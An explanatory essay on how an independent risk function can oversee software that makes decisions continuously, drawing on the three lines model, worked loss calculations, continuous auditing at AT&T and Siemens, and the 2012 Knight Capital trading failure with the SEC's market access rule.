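# Can an independent risk function oversee decisions that software makes continuously?

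## What the second line is, and what changes when software decides continuously

Many large companies, especially banks, divide risk management among three groups. The first line is the business unit that takes a risk and runs the day-to-day checks on it. The second line is the risk and compliance staff who set limits for the business unit, monitor it and challenge it, but do not report to it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. Companies built this arrangement for decisions made one at a time. Software now approves payments, sets prices and places trades continuously, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, send messages and run code in the same way. It is not obvious how much of the second line's work still works when decisions are made continuously.

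For example, a bank's lending team might want to lend £2 million to a haulage firm. The lending team is the first line because it found the customer and will earn the interest. A credit risk officer in the second line reads the accounts, notices that one supermarket contract brings in most of the firm's revenue, and refuses the loan or asks for more security. The lending team can argue and appeal to a committee, but it cannot overrule the officer. A year later, an internal auditor checks a batch of loan files to see whether the risk officers followed the bank's credit policy.

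Risk staff call what the officer did "challenge", meaning critical review by someone with the independence, knowledge and authority to get a decision changed. It also depended on the loan being on hold while the officer read the accounts, a condition so ordinary that nobody would write it into a policy.

### The model and its revisions

*The new three lines model for structuring corporate governance* (Eulerich, 2021) traces the three lines to 2010 guidance from two European associations, one of internal auditors and one of risk managers. The version that spread around the world came from the auditors' international body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Its paper *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) distinguishes functions that own and manage risks, functions that oversee risks, and functions that provide independent assurance. Business managers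 design controls into their own systems and fix them when they fail. Risk, compliance and financial control departments help build those controls and monitor whether they work. Internal audit assesses the whole arrangement and reports its findings to the board.

In that text, the IIA wrote that risk and compliance departments "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because they belong to management and may step in to change controls directly. It reserved the highest level of independence for internal audit.

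In July 2020 the IIA revised the model and dropped the word "defense" because, the IIA (2020) explained, decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities. The revised model describes roles instead of departments. People in second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. A company may combine these roles with first-line roles or keep them separate, and one person may hold both. A chief risk officer may report directly to the board, and the law requires this of some regulated financial institutions. Even then, according to the IIA, the second line is never fully independent of management, because its support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions.

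The IIA has also replaced the 2020 text, with a version dated 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*). *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the core structure and says more about accountability, independence and coordination. According to IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* summary, it addresses boards first and calls for safeguards where the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties.

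### What the critics found

*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Parliament had set up the commission to examine the banks after the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate. The report found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. Risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line, which brought in the revenue and was paid accordingly. Much of the system had become box-ticking, with staff following the process without exercising judgement.

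The Commission's remedy was to separate the control functions more sharply, giving them distinct authority and making named non-executive directors (board members who do not run the company) personally responsible for protecting the functions' independence. It wanted banks to need those directors' agreement before dismissing a chief risk officer or head of compliance. It also warned against letting business units assess the performance of the second-line staff who are supposed to restrain them.

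Academics have made related criticisms. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the model's origins opaque and its effectiveness untested, and they report the argument that spreading responsibility for risk across several groups leaves nobody properly accountable. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor, in *Blurred lines*, interviewed nine first-line and ten second-line staff in financial services and found that the clarity the model promises was often lost in practice. The industry views the model more favourably. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, calls it a force for good, though it also records disputed accountabilities, silos and duplicated work. IIA UK's *Risk management and internal audit* concedes that the model cannot guarantee success, especially where challenge between the lines is weak.

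None of this evidence comes from a controlled test. The Commission looked at banks that had failed or misbehaved, so its findings are good evidence that three lines can exist on paper and do little, but much weaker evidence about how those banks would have fared without them. Nineteen interviews can show that blurring happens, but not how often.

The IIA's 2020 revision answers the critics only in part. It addresses false comfort by telling boards that the second line is not fully independent. But the 2013 text had said nearly the same thing, and five years later Davies and Zhivitskaya were still asking whether the model gives a false sense of security. On blurred responsibility, Parliament's Commission wanted the lines separate, but the revision allows companies to blend them. Eulerich sees the benefit for small firms, which often cannot afford three separate departments, but finds that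 blending leaves the separation of responsibilities unclear. On status, the revision permits a direct line to the board without requiring one, and it does not address the pay gap that the Commission thought had unbalanced the whole system. The Commission also doubted that reorganisation alone would prevent the next failure, which is a reason to examine the work second-line staff do as well as how they are organised.

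### Five activities, and the difference between control and oversight

A second line can oversee software in five ways. It can approve at a gate, a point the software cannot pass without consent, such as its first release or a material change. It can set limits that the software enforces, either through hard blocks, which stop an action and which the user cannot override, or through soft blocks, which warn the user but let them carry on. It can monitor the system live with the power to intervene, which may include a kill switch that stops the system or cancels all its outstanding orders at once. It can review decisions afterwards by reading a sample or by running surveillance, meaning automated searches of the records for signs of misconduct or error. And it can test the controls themselves, for instance by submitting a forbidden transaction to see whether the hard block stops it.

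These activities differ in when they happen and who performs them. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, the AI governance researchers Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, terms that regulators often use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures meant to prevent failure, applied before or during a decision. Examples include a programmed constraint and a requirement that a person approve each output before it takes effect, known as human-in-the-loop. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, leads to repairs, or gives managers a reason to prevent the next failure.

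The two differ in more than timing. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which people attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, or watch it in real time and step in when something goes wrong (human-on-the-loop). They add that such oversight prevents nothing by itself, because a person who spots a fault still needs a control to stop it.

Some of a second line's activities are part oversight and part control. When risk staff decide that no refund may exceed £500, they are making policy, which is oversight, but the software's refusal of a £501 refund is control and involves no risk officer. Reading samples and searching records are plainly oversight. Testing controls is also oversight, of a kind familiar to company boards, because overseeing an organisation includes making sure that its internal controls work. Live monitoring falls between oversight and control,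 and it causes most of the difficulty.

Manheim and Homewood set two conditions for real-time oversight. The person watching must understand the system and its outputs, and must be able to intervene before harm occurs. A car's fuel injection fails the second condition because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers rely on strictly defined limits. Code changes written by a language model can fail the first, because even a reviewer with plenty of time may not know what a change will do to a large system. The system's own developers often don't know either. Adding staff would not help with either problem.

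Both conditions depend on detection, which Manheim and Homewood treat as necessary for every form of oversight. Even with complete logs and unlimited time, an auditor cannot catch an error that does not look like one in the logs.

### Why nobody can approve every decision

The obvious response to risky software is to keep the loan officer's veto and apply it to each decision. The arithmetic rules this out quickly. Suppose a bank's software settles 50,000 refund claims a day, and a competent reviewer needs three minutes for each:

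50,000 × 3 minutes = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours a day

If each person reviewed for eight uninterrupted hours a day, this would take about 310 full-time reviewers, not counting cover for holidays. Hiring them would rebuild the refunds department that the software replaced, and customers would have to wait again.

A bank could instead hire ten reviewers to approve everything, but each claim would then get a little under six seconds of review. According to Manheim and Homewood, a human who approves predetermined outputs puts a veneer of oversight on an automated process. This is arguably worse than having no reviewer, because the bank will have a record that a person approved the refund.

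The software could instead refer only the doubtful cases. If it sends 1% of claims to a person, the load falls to 500 claims and 25 hours of work a day, which three or four people can handle and many businesses could accept. But safety then depends on the rule that picks the 1%. If a fault makes bad refunds look routine, no reviewer will see them. The second line's useful work is then mainly to set and test the referral rule, which is a limit on what the software can decide alone, and only a small part of the work is still case-by-case approval.

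### How the harm adds up

If people cannot stop each bad decision, what matters is how many bad decisions accumulate before someone stops the system. A simple relation captures most of it:

harm = rate of action × harm per action × (detection time + time to stop)

Detection time runs from the start of a fault until someone able to stop it recognises it. Time to stop is the time it then takes to find the person with authority, agree what to do, and switch the software off.

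Suppose, to use invented figures, that a faulty update makes the refund software overpay one claim in ten by £20, an average of £2 per claim. Nobody notices for four days, and switching the software off takes another day. At 50,000 claims a day, the bank loses 50,000 × £2 × 5 = £500,000. A clerk who made the same mistake while handling 160 claims a day, at three minutes each, would lose the bank £1,600 over the same five days. Taking five days to respond was tolerable when the mistake was one clerk's. A department of 310 clerks would also make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out or be noticed by colleagues, whereas the software makes the same mistake everywhere at once.

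Each of the five activities works on some part of the relation, and three of them work on detection time.

| Second-line activity | Change in the example | Term that changes | Loss from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four days to detect, one to stop | None | £500,000 |
| Approval at a gate | Risk staff approve the update for only a tenth of claims at first | Rate of action | £50,000 |
| Enforced limit | Software caps any overpayment at £5 | Harm per action | £125,000 |
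| Live monitoring | One hour to detect, one hour to stop | Detection time and time to stop | About £8,300 |
| Review afterwards | A daily sample exposes the fault after one day | Detection time | £200,000 |
| Testing the controls | A broken alarm becomes less likely | Detection time, on average | £87,500 falls to £16,250 |

The ranking in the last column means little, since other figures would reorder it. How each activity can fail is more informative.

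A gate can do better than the table suggests, because testing before release may find the fault and prevent the loss. But it does nothing about a fault that appears after approval, when customers change their behaviour or another system starts supplying bad data.

The loss under live monitoring is low because the risk officer can stop the software as well as watch it. If the officer sees the fault within an hour but must persuade the refunds team to act, and that takes the usual day, the loss is about £104,000, more than twelve times as much. When software acts faster, even stopping it within an hour may be too slow. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes, a response time that most offices would consider quick.

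Sampling finds common faults quickly but can take weeks to find rare ones. Two reviewers can read about 300 claims a day at three minutes each. If one claim in ten is wrong, they will see around 30 bad refunds on the first day. If the fault instead affects one claim in 10,000 and costs £20,000 each time, the average harm is still £2 per claim and the bank still loses £100,000 a day. But only five claims a day are bad, and the reviewers read just 0.6% of all claims, so on average they will take 33 days to reach the first bad one. Even if they recognise it, the bank will have lost £3.3 million by then.

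Testing the controls differs from the other activities because it acts on a fault only through them. Suppose the bank has live monitoring, but there is a one-in-five chance that the alarm has stopped working without anyone noticing. If it has, detection again takes four days and the loss is about £404,000, even though the stop still takes an hour. The expected loss across both possibilities is £87,500. Regular tests that cut the chance of a failed alarm to one in fifty reduce the expected loss to £16,250. An untested alarm is a small-scale version of what the Commission complained about, a control that reassures people but does not work.

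The relation assumes a steady rate and a steady cost, but some faults accelerate or set off others. It also treats every loss as final, although banks can often reverse a payment if they catch it in time. And it gives no sensible value for a fault that nobody ever detects. For such cases Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure that multiplies coverage (the share of actions that are monitored), detection and remediation. If monitoring covers 60% of a system's actions and detects half the faults in them, and the company can fix 80% of those, it fixes only 24% of all faults.

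### Independence against speed

The refund figures support having a second line that is present while the software runs and has its own authority to stop it. But that function may lose its independence if it takes part in live decisions, and may step in too late if it does not.

The Parliamentary Commission saw a slower form of this problem in compliance staff who help to develop a product and then find it harder to control independently. When software runs continuously, the involvement never ends. A risk officer who watches refunds all day with a kill switch is deciding, minute by minute, to let the system continue. If the refunds turn out to be wrong, the officer's own judgement also needs reviewing. Under the IIA's 2020 text, internal auditors decline to give assurance on activities for which they have recently been responsible, but this rule does not extend to the second line.

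Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line that ends with a human inspector who rejects bad items. Managers can describe this as two systems, a machine and an independent overseer, or as one system with a human part inside it. The inspector does the same work either way, but the choice of description can affect how managers run the system. A bank can likewise describe its live risk monitors as a separate second line while, hour by hour, they work as the last stage of the refunds process. The Commission's "blurred lines" were partly a matter of status and pay. Here the work itself would blur the lines, so protecting the chief risk officer from dismissal would not make them clearer.

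Because the second line stays out of the decisions, it has none of its own to defend, so it can read the records and freely say that the refunds team got it wrong. In the example, it says so after the bank has already lost £100,000, and the bank loses another £100,000 before anyone switches the software off. With the rare and expensive fault, the first warning comes after a loss of about £3.3 million.

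Risk staff can set enforced limits in advance and let the software apply them at its own speed, which avoids the dilemma for faults that someone foresaw well enough to write down. Manheim and Homewood are doubtful about other faults. They think it is impossible to design controls that reliably limit failure where the context shifts or a system's scope of action has no firm bounds. This is a much bigger worry for an AI agent with a browser and a company email account than for refund software. A bank could also split its second line, with one team watching live and another reviewing that team's work. That would recover some independence, but the reviewers would still arrive after the event, and the live team would have become an operation that needs its own second line.

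## Continuous auditing and control monitoring at AT&T and Siemens

Auditors met a version of this problem in the 1980s. They usually arrived after the year had ended and compared a sample of transactions with the paperwork behind them. When companies moved their records onto computers, many auditors worked around the machines by extracting what they needed on paper and checking that, according to *Continuous auditing* (Alles, Tostes and colleagues, 2006). This was hardly practical at AT&T, the American telephone company, which ran large paperless systems in several data centres at once.

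Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built a tool called the Continuous Process Auditing System for the company's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) introduced the method. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) later explained how the tool worked and openly discussed its weaknesses.

### What the AT&T system compared

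The engineers took copies of reports that the billing system already produced for its managers, because putting monitoring code inside the billing software might have slowed it down. One added instruction on the mainframe sent a copy of each report to a collection point, and a program picked up new ones every ten minutes or so. A separate workstation belonging to the auditors then extracted the figures they wanted and stored them in a database. The auditors saw a flowchart of the billing process and could open any stage to inspect its numbers.

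Some of these numbers came straight from the reports, such as how many bills were due to go out, how many the system had held back because of serious data errors, and the total value of those issued. The auditors set a standard for each, and the workstation raised an alarm when a number exceeded it. Other checks compared numbers with each other. One of Vasarhelyi's examples is an equation that should hold whatever the volume of business:

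dollars billed = invoices received − value rejected by error checks ± change in the value of invoices held back

If the two sides differ by more than a set margin, money has gone missing between two stages of the process, and an auditor can see this without reading any bills.

Ratios between stages did similar work. In Vasarhelyi's illustration, a fictitious system bills long-distance calls that arrive on magnetic tapes. On average 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, a call costs $0.71, and 47% of customers get a 25% discount. One tape should therefore produce bills worth

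(130,000 ÷ 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

If 100 tapes arrive and the bills come to $2.9 million instead of about $3.5 million, an auditor should find out why.

The hard part is deciding how far a ratio may drift before it raises an alarm. Vasarhelyi's 2.3 tapes per dataset averages two groups of suppliers: independent telephone companies, at 0.7, and the Bell companies, at 2.7. Suppose the auditors accept anything between 1.8 and 2.8. A day with many tapes from independents would then set off a false alarm, while a real fall in the Bell ratio from 2.7 to 2.0 would go unnoticed. Setting separate limits for each group solves both problems, but only if someone knows the groups differ. Vasarhelyi thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set good thresholds and would have to learn by using the system.

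Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. Minor alarms concerned faults in the auditing system itself. Low-level operational alarms went to the managers running the billing. More serious alarms went to an auditor, who would start an investigation, and the most serious also went to top management. Auditors could in principle wait for an alarm before getting involved, which Vasarhelyi calls "audit by exception".

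Tests that auditors had run once a year now ran every day. This cut the time needed to detect any fault that disturbed the totals from as much as a year to about a day. The time needed to stop a fault did not change, because the workstation only read copies of reports and could not halt a billing run.

The tool tested AT&T's billing every day with rules taken from manuals, system charts, managers and auditors. Vasarhelyi concedes that there was "very little validation" of these rules, a weakness that the tool's users could easily have overlooked.

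### What Siemens could automate

Siemens, the German engineering group, runs much of its business on SAP, software that handles accounting, purchasing and similar processes. By 2005 its auditors could not audit each site often enough to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened companies' duties over their financial controls. *Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015), a master's thesis that draws on published studies of the Siemens project, reports that each audit took almost 70 person-days and that the team could visit each site only once every two years. Siemens wanted a solution that did not require more auditors.

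In *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018, first published in 2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe the pilot they ran with Siemens's American IT audit department. The pilot system monitored the controls around business processes, whereas the AT&T tool had followed the flow of bills. It ran as an independent layer on top of SAP, with read-only access. The team divided the existing audit programme into steps that a computer could carry out, which they call "formalizable", and steps that it could not.

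A step is formalizable if someone can write down in advance what counts as a pass. The IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a guide for internal auditors whose third edition appeared in 2025, gives password length, approval levels and access rights as examples. Software can read each of these and compare it with a required value. Judging whether a supervisor really supervises, or whether two employees with separate logins are doing each other's jobs, is much harder to automate. For such controls, Vasarhelyi had proposed that people observe the work, run trial tests and enter a rating by hand.

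Estimates of the share that can be automated vary, partly because they count different things. Walker, citing the 2006 study, reports that about half of the controls needed little or no change to suit the new system and that the team could re-engineer a further quarter. Citing a 2012 study, Walker reports that Siemens first expected to automate 25% of audit actions but found, once the work was under way, that it could automate 68%. The rise fits the conclusion of Alles and colleagues that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's work can be formalised.

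These percentages are shares of a checklist and do not measure how many faults the new checks found or missed. The checks also changed as the team rewrote them for a computer. An auditor who used to ask an administrator which people could approve payments, and perhaps noticed some hesitation, might now receive a complete and accurate list of accounts. The list is better evidence of who has access, but the auditor learns less about the administrator. Siemens also expected some of the remaining 32% to become unnecessary, since daily automated tests would supply more frequent and consistent evidence. That is reasonable where a manual check tested the same thing as an automated one. But if nobody has automated any test of supervision, running the other tests every day will not make up for its absence.

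### Correct settings and correct decisions

The two projects show why it helps to separate three practices that people often call by the same name. Continuous control monitoring is automated, frequent testing of whether controls are in place and working. Transaction monitoring checks individual transactions against rules or expected values. Continuous auditing may use the techniques of either, but internal auditors run it to give the board independent assurance. The IIA's guide groups the first two together as "continuous monitoring" and assigns them to the first and second lines. Applied to the refund software from the previous section, they would look like this:

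| Practice | Who runs it | What it would check |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control monitoring | First or second line | Whether the £500 limit is still switched on, and who last changed it |
| Transaction monitoring | First or second line | Whether each refund matches what the customer paid |
| Continuous auditing | Third line | Whether the monitoring ran, and whether managers acted on its alarms |

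A company can pass every check of its settings and still make bad decisions. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a manager with authority to spend $1,000 who splits a large purchase into several smaller ones. The limit is set correctly and the software enforces it on every order, yet the manager has spent far more than the company allows. An auditor would have to add up the orders to detect the overspending. Similarly, refund software with a working £500 limit could pay £40 to thousands of customers who were owed nothing.

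Auditors who check decisions still need to check settings. Alles, Tostes and colleagues argue that the two kinds of testing merge in a continuous audit, because each test of a transaction also tests the automated controls around it. But a transaction tests only the controls it triggers. If someone removes the £500 limit by mistake, refunds of £30 and £80 will look normal as long as nobody claims more than £500. A daily check of the setting would find the missing limit before it cost anything.

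A company can check every day which accounts an AI agent can reach, how much it may spend, which tools it may use and which version of the model it runs on, much as the Siemens pilot checked settings in SAP. The AT&T method is harder to apply because it relies on quantities that should carry through from one stage to the next, as when telephone calls become charges and charges become bills. A company can reconcile an agent's payments this way, but not its emails to customers, which have no expected total. Checking settings also gives less assurance about an agent's decisions than about those of ordinary software, because an agent can behave differently in two similar cases under identical settings.

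### Sampling and full coverage

Supporters of continuous auditing often mention that it can test every transaction, whereas a traditional auditor reads a sample. The benefit is easy to calculate. If a share p of all items contains an error, a randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such items are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore

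1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error affects one item in 1,000, a sample of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including an affected item. A sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes a sample of 2,995.

The rare refund fault from the previous section, which affects one claim in 10,000, also looks worse under this formula. The two reviewers would need 33 days on average to reach a bad claim, with a 37% chance of not having seen one by then. To be 95% sure of seeing one, they would need about 100 days, during which the bank would lose £10 million. Software that reads all 50,000 claims would come across about five bad ones on the first day.

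Coming across an error is different from recognising it. If a reader recognises a share r of the errors they see, the chance of detecting at least one becomes

1 − (1 − rp)^n

A person who recognises 80% of errors and reads 1,000 items has a 55% chance of catching the one-in-1,000 fault. An automated test with no rule for that fault has an r of zero, so it has no chance of catching it, however many items it checks. Vasarhelyi worried about losing what he calls the "sniff test", a person's ability to notice something odd that no programmer had anticipated. A company lost it when it automated its invoicing and removed the supervisor who used to sign off a clerk's work.

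It therefore makes sense to have software apply the written rules to every item and have people read a random sample of the items it passed. If they read 3,000 of those and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one passed item in 1,000 contains an error they would have recognised. This is little work for a second line, and it tests the rules as well as the transactions.

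### Too many alarms

Full coverage tends to produce more alarms than anyone can read. Alles and colleagues identify preventing "alarm floods" as one of the critical tasks of the Siemens project. Running checks more often can be enough to cause one. Suppose an audit programme contains 300 checks, each with a 1% chance of raising a false alarm every time it runs. The programme produces about three false alarms if it runs once every two years, which an auditor can clear up in an afternoon. It produces about 2,190 if it runs every day for two years. The ratio of false alarms to real ones is worse when real cases are very rare, as they are in surveillance for market abuse.

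The Siemens team used two remedies, arranging alarms in a hierarchy and assigning them to recipients by role. In a hierarchy, one faulty setting that trips 40 checks can appear as one problem with 40 consequences. An alarm about a database password goes to a database administrator rather than the head of audit. The four levels at AT&T had combined both ideas in a simple form. The IIA's guide adds that sensitive thresholds can flag many transactions at first, but that the workload should fall as auditors refine their tests and managers improve the controls.

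The workload can also fall because people who are tired of alarms raise the threshold. If the first line controls the threshold, it can reduce what the second line sees without hiding any records. Routing carries a similar risk, since a low-level alarm that goes only to the refunds manager may be the earliest sign of a serious fault. A second line can guard against both by approving threshold changes and keeping its own copy of every alarm, including those that someone else has closed. Alarms are still useful only if somebody acts on them in time, and failure to do so was part of the problem in a trading error at Citigroup in 2022.

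### Who should own the monitoring tool

The AT&T and Siemens tools both served internal auditors, and their designers kept them separate from the systems being tested. The AT&T workstation held copies of the data, and the Siemens layer had read-only access. This separation protected the evidence, because the people running the billing could not adjust what the auditors saw, and it kept the auditors from damaging the systems.

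Technical separation leaves open who is responsible for the monitoring. Operating managers who receive the auditors' alarms every day may come to rely on them and stop doing their own checks. The auditors are then running one of the company's controls, which they will eventually have to evaluate. Vasarhelyi did not treat this as a serious obstacle. In the 1996 account, continuous control monitoring is a method for managers, but auditors help to design the controls, set the standards and stay involved "from cradle-to-grave". Alles, Tostes and colleagues see independence problems mainly for outside auditors, such as who pays the start-up costs and who owns the resulting work. They write that internal auditors face no independence issues with the firm.

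The IIA now takes a stricter view. According to its guide, management should own continuous monitoring, and auditors who take over ownership may impair their independence and objectivity. Auditors may run the first tests of a control and then hand the technique to managers. After that, they should test the monitoring itself by examining the anomalies it found, what managers did about them, and who can change the software. The less thoroughly management monitors, the more testing auditors should do themselves.

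That last piece of advice is sensible, but it could tempt a business unit to keep neglecting its monitoring, because the auditors would do extra testing at no cost to the unit. The auditors would have to keep reporting the missing monitoring as a failure, even while their own tests made up for it.

To an auditor, the first and second lines are both management, so the guide offers less help in dividing the tool between them. The same reasoning applies between those two lines, though. If risk officers write the rules that monitor refunds, tune the thresholds and clear the alarms, they will be poorly placed to criticise the monitoring when it misses something. It seems better for the refunds team to own and run the tool while the second line decides what it must cover and tests it with deliberately faulty refunds. The second line would also need its own access to the underlying data. Walker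 similarly warns that an administrator who both collects and reviews computer logs has an opportunity to manipulate them, and recommends storing them on a server that the administrator does not control. This arrangement costs more than a single shared tool, and the second line would need people who can write and read such tests.

### Use and results in 2025 and 2026

Continuous auditing has spread more slowly than its early supporters expected. Alles, Tostes and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in which half of American companies already used some continuous auditing techniques, and 31% of the rest planned to. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025) surveyed 405 audit leaders, most of them in the United States. AuditBoard (2025), which sponsored the survey, reports that 74% of chief audit executives named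 continuous monitoring as an important technology skill for the future, but only 28% described their use of data analytics as high or advanced. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not show a decline. A company with only a few scripts could easily have counted as a user in 2006.

The IIA's *The Evolution of Data Analytics in Internal Audit* (April 2026) presents audit departments' assessments of their own work. The departments report that analytics has improved their coverage, insight and efficiency, but that they still have gaps in data and skills.

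*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Median losses were 53% lower at organisations that used proactive data monitoring and analysis than at those that did not, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown.

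The comparison does not show that monitoring caused the whole difference. It also shows losses 55% lower with management review and 50% lower with a formal code of conduct. A code of conduct cannot block a payment or raise an alarm, so much of that 50% probably comes from the kind of company that writes one, which is likely to have other controls too. The same may be true of companies that monitor their data. The study also covers only discovered fraud by employees, whose methods may have little in common with a software fault.

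ACFE also found that more than half of the frauds occurred because a control was missing or someone overrode one. Monitoring could help with overrides if the software records them, but it helps less with a control that nobody designed, since the tool has no setting to check. Walker quotes a warning from NIST, the American standards agency, that continuously monitoring weak or ineffective controls can create "a false sense of security".

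Monitoring tools are becoming harder to check. AT&T's auditors could read the equation that set off an alarm. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* found that 25% of organisations use AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in 2024, but only 6% of respondents feel completely confident explaining how such models reach their decisions.

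## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unintended trades

Testing a company's existing controls will not reveal which ones are missing. The trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic firm-wide limit on how much its software could buy and sell. When that software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of unintended trades cost Knight more than $460 million.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the firm and fined it $12 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes both the fault and the controls around it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

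### How the fault arose

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which took orders from the firm's other systems and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares and no exchange had that many on offer, the router would split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and keep sending them until the customer had all 10,000.

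Power Peg, an old feature of the router, used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it back on.

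In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Setting the flag to "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if the engineers removed Power Peg from every server.

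The router ran on eight servers. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed the eighth server. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

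In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 80 of those stocks, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it was about $3.15 billion short, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors gained or lost from the fault too.

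### The emails and the attempted fix

Some orders for the new programme were for trading before the official opening. From about 8.01 a.m., these orders caused an internal system to email a group of Knight staff. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The group had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9.30.

Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making the messages part of its monitoring. That is probably right, but only if the person reading them knew the router well. Anyone else could have found it reassuring to read that a long-abandoned feature was disabled.

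Senior staff saw large positions building up soon after the opening, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router went on trading while the technology team looked for the cause. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This was an understandable response to trouble that started just after an update, but it spread the fault, because the old code then handled the flagged orders on those servers too.

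The team was trying to diagnose the problem before stopping it. A kill switch would have let them stop the trading first and diagnose the problem afterward, provided someone had the authority to use it without knowing the cause.

### What the monitoring tool showed

Knight's main risk monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades had taken place. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show each account's limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate on the morning of the unintended trades. PMON could not stop the router from sending orders.

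The unwanted shares were accumulating in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Because positions entered the account from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight met neither of Manheim and Homewood's conditions for real-time oversight, which are understanding the system and being able to intervene in time. More people watching PMON would have seen the same late figures and still had no way to stop the orders. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group had the technique that was missing here, an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

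Knight ran most of its checks for mistaken orders before orders reached the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so there was no reason for those checks to reject them. The router capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that, like these, arrived before the opening for the exchange's opening auction. Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. AT&T's auditors had made the same kind of comparison between stages of telephone billing two decades earlier.

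### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar electronic market, for themselves or for customers.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives an example of the danger. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes:

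1,000 × 120 seconds × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Even a person who responded quickly might take two minutes, so the SEC required brokers to use automated controls that block bad orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks like a mistake.

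Brokers must count orders as they send them, without waiting to see which ones result in trades. Some strategies send many orders and complete only a few, so a broker may discount the total using a model of how many will go through, as long as it keeps checking the model's accuracy. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff reject "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets an excessive order out and immediately tries to cancel it. They allow manual checks when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand, but the checks must be automated if any electronic system helps to execute the order.

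The rule requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can buy the software from someone else, but it must be able to monitor the controls and be the only one able to adjust them. It can hand certain regulatory checks to another broker that knows the end customer better, but it must keep control of the financial limits. Before the rule, some brokers had let customers trade under the broker's identity with no checks except the customers' own assurances, and the SEC objected that these customers were in effect policing themselves.

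This requirement separates the broker from its customers, but it leaves open whether the trading desk or the risk department should hold the controls inside the broker. A trading desk that can raise its own limits is also policing itself. European rules, by contrast, require an independent function to monitor trading algorithms in real time.

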